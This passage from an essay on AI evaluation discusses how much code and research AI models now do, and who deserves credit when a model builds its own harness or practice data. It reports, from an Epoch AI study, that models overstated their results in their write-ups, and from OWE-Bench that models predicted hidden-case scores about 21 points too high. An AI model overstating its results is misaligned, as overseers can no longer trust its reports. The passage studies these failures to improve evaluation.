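The new label is an improvement, but it covers very different kinds of help. Sumner's "try again" and a mathematician's choice of method could both fall under it. A short description of what the people did would be more informative than any of the three labels.

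### AI as the developer

Developers now delegate much of their own work to models. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said the same month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

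These figures are compatible, because writing code is different from working out what it should do. An engineer could tell a model to check the differences between the numbers in a series, and then the ratios. The model would then write the entire program, even though the engineer had found the solution. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. That share is much smaller than 90% and more relevant to who deserves credit. Google DeepMind seems to see its position similarly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

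*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so evaluators can't tell from their scores whether they were better researchers or benefited from someone else's solution. This is Chollet's problem again, except that the AI is now the developer whose skill is being tested. To test an AI developer fairly, evaluators need a new invention for each generation of models, one too recent to be in the training data.

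A model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month that others made little progress on a training method, but the systems weren't the same, since Anthropic used an unreleased research model for 3-SAT. The tasks also differ in how quickly a model can detect an error. It can check a step in a proof almost at once, whereas it has to run an experiment to test a new training method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that AI research agents' recent successes have come on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that research involves much more than that.

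A single percentage for "AI research" hides these differences. Epoch AI has begun a more detailed account, which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A similar list for one system could show which parts of its preparation came from people.

### An AI developer can prepare for the wrong cases

AI models, like human developers, often build systems that do better on familiar cases than on new ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours each. One task was to design an electric aircraft, and another was to train a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The model could test its work on some cases while building it. A separate program then scored the finished work on hidden cases that the model could not inspect or query.

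Where the researchers could score both sets of cases the same way, models averaged 18 points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was 10 to 22 points for most models, but 35 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the hidden cases, at 54.6%.

The models also predicted their own scores on the hidden cases, and these predictions were 21 points too high on average. Simply repeating the score from the visible cases would have given a prediction about 18 points too high, so the models apparently didn't lower their predictions to account for cases they hadn't seen.

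The visible cases were still informative. Each model attempted every task eight times. For the seven strongest models, the attempt with the highest hidden score scored about 14 to 18 points above the average attempt. Selecting the attempt with the highest visible score instead kept about half of that gain.

Some of the gap is probably not due to overfitting. On some tasks the hidden cases deliberately differ from the visible ones and may be harder. Greater difficulty also explained part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic's word problems. Human engineers given the same hours and cases might also show a gap, and testing a few would help to interpret the 18-point gap. The scores are low partly because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well on.

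Still, judging by the forecasts, a model that builds its own harness and tests it on public games is likely to report too favourable a result, even if it is trying to be accurate. Finding out how the harness will do elsewhere requires hidden cases, just as it would if a person had built it.

### Where the developer ends and the system begins

Suppose a model reads the number-series test and writes the two-rule program instead of an engineer. Chollet's distinction between a process and its product still applies, but the credit for writing the program goes to the model.

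The harder case is a model that prepares itself, for example by writing its own harness or generating its own practice puzzles. A lot can depend on who gets the credit, as near-perfect results with harnesses like NVIDIA's AVO suggest. There are at least four places to draw the line:

| What counts as the system | Who gets credit for a harness the model wrote before the test |
|---|---|
| The trained model alone | The developer, since the harness is outside help |
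| Whatever exists when the task arrives | Nobody, since the harness is prior knowledge |
| The model and everything it has made | The model |
| The model, its tools and its human developers | All of them together |

The first answer makes models easy to compare and resembles ARC Prize's original rule against harnesses. But it would deny a model credit for a tool it designed unaided. The model is no less able for using its own tool, just as a person is no less able for bringing their own well-organised notes to a job.

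Chollet gives the second answer. He cares about what a system does after it meets the task, so who did the work before that makes no difference. A harness counts in the model's favour if the model writes it during the test, but not if it was written a week earlier. His formulas are more lenient than this suggests, because practice puzzles that a model computes entirely from what it already contains add almost no information, and so count as neither extra knowledge nor extra experience. Puzzles, rules or checks that people supply do count.

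Crediting a model for everything it has made can lead evaluators to mistake preparation for generalisation. A model that has read the number-series test and then practises on a million progressions of its own has anticipated the test just as the engineer did. Developer-aware generalisation would therefore mean success on cases that were new to the system and to every person or machine that prepared it. Evaluators would have to hide tasks from AI systems that act as developers as carefully as they hide them from human developers, which is difficult when those systems read the web.

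The fourth answer is to stop dividing the credit. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a company can achieve with its models, but it is of little use to a customer, who gets the model without the company's researchers.

An unsolved problem is new wherever we draw the line between the model and its developers, because nobody had the solution. Solving one is therefore unusually strong evidence that someone or something found a solution, but it doesn't establish who or what found it, as Pagano's case shows.

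For most purposes, it is best to draw the line around whatever will still be there when the next unfamiliar task arrives. A company that buys only the two-rule program can't handle a Fibonacci series. If it also has the model that wrote the program, and the model can add the missing rule without being told what it is, the company has bought an ability as well as a skill. Likewise, a mathematics department that plans to have a number theorist work with Cogentic should look at the Cohen–Lenstra proof, while one that plans to run it alone should look at the six papers from November.

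Evaluators could test for this directly by letting an AI developer prepare a system for one kind of task, switching to another kind without warning, and then letting the AI developer respond without human help. The score before the response would measure the system it had built, and the improvement afterwards would measure the AI developer's skill.
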